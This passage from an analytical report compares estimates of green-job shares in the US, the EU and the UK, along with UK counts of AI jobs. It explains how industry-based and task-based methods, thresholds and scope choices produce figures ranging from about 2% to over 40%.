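| BLS survey of products, 2011 | 2.6% | Scope: products for sale instead of cleaner processes |
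| Green intensity of employment, 2006–2014 | 2% to 3% | Method: tasks instead of products |
| Everyone in new or enhanced occupations | 11% | Threshold: whole jobs instead of fractions |
| Bowen and colleagues, 2014 | 19.4% | Scope: adds increased-demand occupations |

The counts range from 2.6% to 19.4%. The choice between an industry-based and a task-based method accounts for almost none of that gap, although it determines who is counted. Counting whole jobs instead of fractions adds eight or nine percentage points, and including the increased-demand group adds about eight more.

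Vona and his co-authors compared their task-based figures with the BLS survey of products, industry by industry, and found a correlation of 50.5%. Apostel and Barslund call this a relatively high degree of overlap. The correlation looks modest, though, because one set of figures accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other.

Two other American estimates fall in the middle of the range. Peters searched O\*NET's task descriptions for green keywords, without using its official green lists, and got 6.4%. Georgeson and Maslin searched almost 1,600 data sources for sales of about 3,800 green products, and their figure for 2015–16 works out at 7.1%, or 9.5 million full-time jobs. That is nearly three times the BLS count of 2011. They used a different product list and also looked for green companies outside the industries that BLS surveyed. Scope and method therefore both contribute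 to the gap, but the published figures don't show how much each adds.

### How the 19.4% is built up

Bowen and colleagues counted the people who worked in O\*NET's three groups of green occupations in 2014. Together, the groups employed 19.4% of American workers, and new and emerging occupations accounted for only 1.2 percentage points of that. Almost all the other workers in these groups were in occupations that existed long before people talked about a green economy.

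They call the new and enhanced groups directly green and the increased-demand group indirectly green. The indirect jobs include carpenters, electricians, supervisors and customer service representatives and, judging by Vona's similar count, make up a little over two-fifths of the total.

In construction, 59.7% of workers are in one of the three groups, compared with exactly half in manufacturing and 2.9% in health care. The manufacturing share is so high because the groups include workers in occupations that a greener economy would change or need more of, even if those workers don't make green products. Bowen and colleagues say only that 19.4% of workers *could* currently have green jobs, so "one in five American jobs is green" would misstate their result.

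They correctly attribute part of the gap with the BLS figure to their own much broader definition. But they are wrong that jobs must involve green tasks to meet the BLS definition, since the survey behind the 2.6% counted security guards and secretaries at all-green establishments. Their 1.2% for new and emerging occupations is fairly close to the BLS total, which they treat as a sign that their data are sound. The similarity means little, because the two figures describe different workers.

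Even the 1.2% may be too high. Employment figures were available only for broader occupations, so Bowen and colleagues split the workers in each one equally among its specialisms. This method counts half of all chief executives as chief sustainability officers, which may help explain why new and emerging green occupations seem to employ 4.8% of workers in company management but only 0.5% in construction.

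### European estimates from 2% to 40%

The range is even wider in Europe, partly because the counts rely on crosswalks from American occupations. The cleanest comparison comes from Scholl and co-authors' OECD working paper, which tested greenness scores on Portuguese firms and applied several rules to data on the same workers from 2017. Every rule in the table starts from O\*NET's new and enhanced occupations.

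| Rule for each Portuguese occupation | Green share of jobs |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone counts if any matching American occupation is green | 17.9% |
| Count the share of matching occupations that are green, weighted by employment | 10.1% to 12.1% |
| The same share, unweighted | 8.7% to 10.2% |
| Count the average share of tasks that are green, unweighted | 2.6% |
| The same average, weighted by employment | 1.5% |

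The highest figure is 12 times the lowest. All the figures use the same method, country and list of green occupations, and the whole gap comes from differences in thresholds and averaging.

The count also depends on the method in Britain. Valero, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Are ‘green’ jobs good jobs*, used all three O\*NET groups, including increased demand. When they counted everyone in a British occupation with at least one green American match, 39% of jobs were green. When they averaged the matches, 17% were. For example, if a British occupation has 1,000 workers and ten American matches, one of them green, the first rule counts 1,000 green jobs and the second counts 100. They consider the higher figure a likely overestimate.

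Bowen and Hancké's 40% estimate for the EU in 2016 uses the any-match rule and all three groups. Averaging gives 17% to 22% for 15 European countries in 2019, so the any-match rule roughly doubles the total. Cambridge Econometrics put the 2009 figure even higher, at 44.5%, with 18.1% of workers in enhanced-skills occupations and 26.4% in increased-demand ones. That total excludes new and emerging jobs.

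Leaving out the increased-demand group and requiring a minimum share of green tasks lowers the figure again. OECD's *Labour market effects of greening the economy* puts green jobs at 8% of EU employment, ranging from 5% in Greece to 10% in Estonia and the United Kingdom. The industry-based count of environmental goods and services is less than 3%, because it covers only work on listed products. An electrician who doesn't work on solar panels or any other listed product is included in the 40% but not in the industry-based count.

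### AI jobs in the United Kingdom

Counts of AI jobs within one country vary even more. The first two shares here are job counts from the government's AI sector study divided by about 27.4 million full-time equivalent jobs, the total implied by official employment figures for 2024.

| Count for the UK | Share | Main difference from the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All staff at dedicated AI companies, 2024 | 0.11% of jobs | |
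| The same, plus AI staff at diversified companies, 2024 | 0.31% of jobs | Scope: adds companies that also sell other things |
| People with the skills to build AI, 2019 | Just under 0.5% of jobs | Method: skills instead of employers |
| Advertisements with at least one AI skill, 2018 to mid-2024 | 0.8% of advertisements | Method: advertised jobs instead of existing ones |
| Advertisements for occupations highly exposed to AI, 2021–22 | 45% of advertisements | Scope: jobs that AI could change |

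The first four figures differ by a factor of seven, a fairly small spread for counts with so little in common. The skills estimate is five years older than the company figures, so the gap between them would probably be wider if both described 2024.

The jump to 45% comes from counting exposed jobs. Similarly, the 19.4% and 40% figures for green jobs are high because they include people whose occupations may grow as the economy gets greener. In both fields, the largest figures count people a transition might affect, while the smaller ones count people who do the work or depend on selling it.

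### The European Commission's comparison

Most of these studies use only one method, so the differences between their counts reflect years and countries as well as definitions. *Assessing Green Job Dynamics in the EU* (Maldonado, Vandeplas and colleagues, 2024), a discussion paper for the European Commission, avoids much of this problem by comparing three measures for the same countries. One is the industry-based count of environmental goods and services. The other two are task-based and apply occupation profiles, from O\*NET and ESCO respectively, to the EU's labour force survey.

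Two of the three measures show green jobs increasing in recent years. The exception is probably the O\*NET measure, because Villani and colleagues found almost no growth with it in 24 European countries. A minister could therefore cite a recognised method to claim either that green employment was growing or that it had stalled.

Some findings are more consistent across measures. Men are more likely than women to have green jobs, and industry, construction and agriculture account for most of these jobs, though the share in services is rising. But estimates of where the jobs are and how skilled the workers are depend on the measure. Maldonado and colleagues also find that patterns by age and sex differ between measures, so the size of the gap between men and women is less certain than its direction.

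Maldonado and colleagues judge the industry-based measure the most reliable of the three. That is reasonable for a total, given the trouble with translating American occupations, although their paper appeared before Eurostat cut its count for 2022 by more than a million jobs. The measure is of limited use for studying workers, presumably because environmental accounts record products and jobs but not people's qualifications. They therefore recommend also using the task-based measures and checking whether a result holds when the method changes. This is good advice, but few of the studies that quote a single percentage follow it.

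### Separate counts for output and processes

The ILO's solution is to publish several separate counts. Stoevska (2019), in *Statistical definition of employment in the environmental sector and green jobs*, records that the International Conference of Labour Statisticians adopted guidelines on green jobs in October 2013. The guidelines distinguish employment in environmental output from employment in cleaner processes.

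The ILO's proposals to the conference explain why each group needs its own method. For output, a statistical office can use the same revenue rule as BLS. The ILO likes this rule because it includes administrators, accountants and cleaners, who contribute indirectly.

For cleaner processes, the office has to ask about individual jobs, because occupation titles give too little information. The ILO's example is a planning engineer who spends part of the week installing recycling equipment and the rest getting permission for ordinary commercial premises. Like BLS, the ILO suggests a threshold of half the person's working time.

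The two counts overlap, so they can't be added together. Suppose a firm has 100 staff, 70% of its output is environmental, and 30 of its staff work on cleaner processes. If those 30 are spread across the business in proportion to output, 21 of them are already among the 70 in the first count, so the correct total is 79 rather than 100. An office can correct for the overlap only if it has both kinds of information about the same establishment.

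The ILO has separate categories for decent work and for jobs at suppliers, and the choice of which to include can affect a count more than the choice between industry and task. A GHK study of Bangladesh that followed the ILO's approach found that 7% of jobs were directly green and another 8% were at suppliers. Only 2% were both green and decent. Green employment in Bangladesh was therefore 2%, 7% or 15%, depending on which groups a reader includes.

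Urban and colleagues have since proposed a scheme with four elements: inputs, outputs, processes and job quality. Using more elements describes a job more fully, but anyone who needs a single total still has to decide which elements a job must satisfy to be counted.

### Britain's counts by industry, occupation and firm

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) uses one definition of a green job and measures it in three ways. The definition covers employment in an activity that helps to protect or restore the environment, including work that limits climate change or adapts to it. The latest edition, from March 2026, gives these results:

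| Approach | Whom it counts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industry | Workers in green activities, such as recycling and renewable energy | 652,100 full-time equivalents in 2024, or about 2.4% |
| Occupation | People who say that any part of their main job is green, after checks | 13% of working adults in mid-2025 |
| Firm | Everyone in the ten industries with the lowest emissions | 12.6 million full-time equivalents in 2024, or 46.0% |

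The headline figure comes from the industry approach and includes nuclear power, which ONS lists separately so that people who don't consider it green can subtract it.

For the occupation approach, ONS asks people directly instead of relying on O\*NET, and their answers need a lot of checking. In an earlier round, 23% of those who called part of their job green also said they spent no time on green activities, according to ONS's *Developing estimates of green jobs in the UK* (2025). In 2025, 26% of respondents said part of their job was green, but ONS accepted only half of these answers after comparing them with the respondents' occupation, industry and activities. A person's industry can therefore still affect an estimate that is meant to be independent of industry.

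The threshold matters here too. Only about 3% of working adults always do green work, and another 3% or so often do.

The firm approach hardly measures green jobs yet. ONS has no data on individual firms for this purpose, so it ranks whole industries by their total emissions. The ten lowest produce 4.6% of emissions from UK businesses and other employers. An industry can rank low because its work is clean or because it is small, and the figures leave out emissions by suppliers. ONS presents the ranking as a measure of one aspect of greenness, and it is more useful for industries with high emissions. The five highest employ 4.2 million full-time equivalents, a rough estimate of how many people work where the largest changes have to happen.

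ONS says the three approaches serve different needs and warns against adding their counts together. Publishing the counts side by side is probably the most honest option, though it relies on readers not picking the number they like best.

### Matching the definition to the question

| Purpose | Most suitable count | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial policy | Industry-based, with suppliers shown separately | Outsourced staff disappear from the total |
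| Training | Task-based, with working time if possible | Occupation titles hide who needs new skills |
| Job-creation claims | Industry-based, with the same rules in every year | Existing jobs start to count as green or AI jobs |
| Wage comparisons | Task-based, for individual jobs | Differences between firms look like a reward for green or AI work |
| Regional planning | Industry-based for closures and investment, task-based for skills | A national average replaces local facts |

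Industrial policy concerns whole firms, so an industry-based total serves it well. Planning training takes more than a single total. Robins and co-authors estimated that the green transition could affect 21% of British workers, but only about half of them, 3.2 million people, would need new skills. The other 3.1 million were in occupations where demand might grow without much change in the work. The first group needs courses for people already in the job, while the second group's occupations may need more apprentices on existing courses. A college that planned retraining for the full 21% would offer about twice as many places as necessary.

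Claims about job creation depend on changes over time, so consistent rules matter more than a perfect definition. ONS's revised figures show that green jobs fell by 10,800 between 2023 and 2024, to 652,100. Comparing the 2024 figure with the unrevised 2023 figure of 690,900, from the July 2025 edition, would give a fall of 38,800. The change also depends on which industries are counted. Nuclear power gained 9,200 jobs in 2024, so the fall would have been 20,000 without it.

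Wage comparisons are the most sensitive to the definition, which can change whether green jobs appear to pay more or less than others. Muro and co-authors looked at American occupations that are common in clean-energy industries, and found that those in clean-energy production paid 19.1% more per hour than the national average. In Sweden, Krueger and co-authors defined greenness by industry, and found that the fifth of industries that people considered most environmentally friendly paid between 8.7% and 12.6% less than others. In Norway, Godøy and Isaksen found that green firms pay similar workers 6.6% extra, but that polluting firms pay 14.2% extra.

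These studies disagree partly because they use different definitions, but also because they cover different countries and don't all adjust for education and experience. None of them can show whether a worker gains by learning green tasks, though Cass and colleagues come closest, with their estimate of about 2%. They conclude that pay alone may not persuade enough people to learn green skills, which strengthens the case for publicly funded training. A finance ministry that saw only the 19.1% estimate could easily conclude that workers had good reason to pay for their own courses.

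### Whether green jobs are urban or rural

Different counts can lead to opposite conclusions about regional policy. The OECD's 2023 study, which used a 10% cut-off, usually found the highest shares of green jobs in capital regions. This suggests that cities are ahead and rural areas need help to attract green work. A year later, Bassanini and colleagues, also at the OECD, found that green-driven occupations are more common in rural areas than in urban ones.

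The main reason is probably that the second study includes the increased-demand group. Suppose a city and a rural district each have 1,000 workers. In the city, 120 people are in occupations that pass the 10% test and 60 are in increased-demand occupations. In the rural district, the figures are 90 and 130. The city has the larger green share if only the first group is counted (12% against 9%), but the rural district does if both are counted (22% against 18%).

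Part of the contrast may be geographical, since a capital region can include countryside and most cities aren't capitals. But Bassanini and colleagues find the same divide within their own data. New and emerging green occupations are mostly highly skilled and employ highly educated people in urban areas, while the other green-driven occupations tend to need less education.

Under the ONS firm approach, a planner would focus on London, where 62.2% of full-time equivalent employees work in the ten industries with the lowest emissions, compared with 38.6% in the East Midlands. Those shares are little help in deciding where to train people. A rural council deciding how many electricians to train should look at green-driven occupations, and a city trying to attract environmental engineers should look at green tasks.
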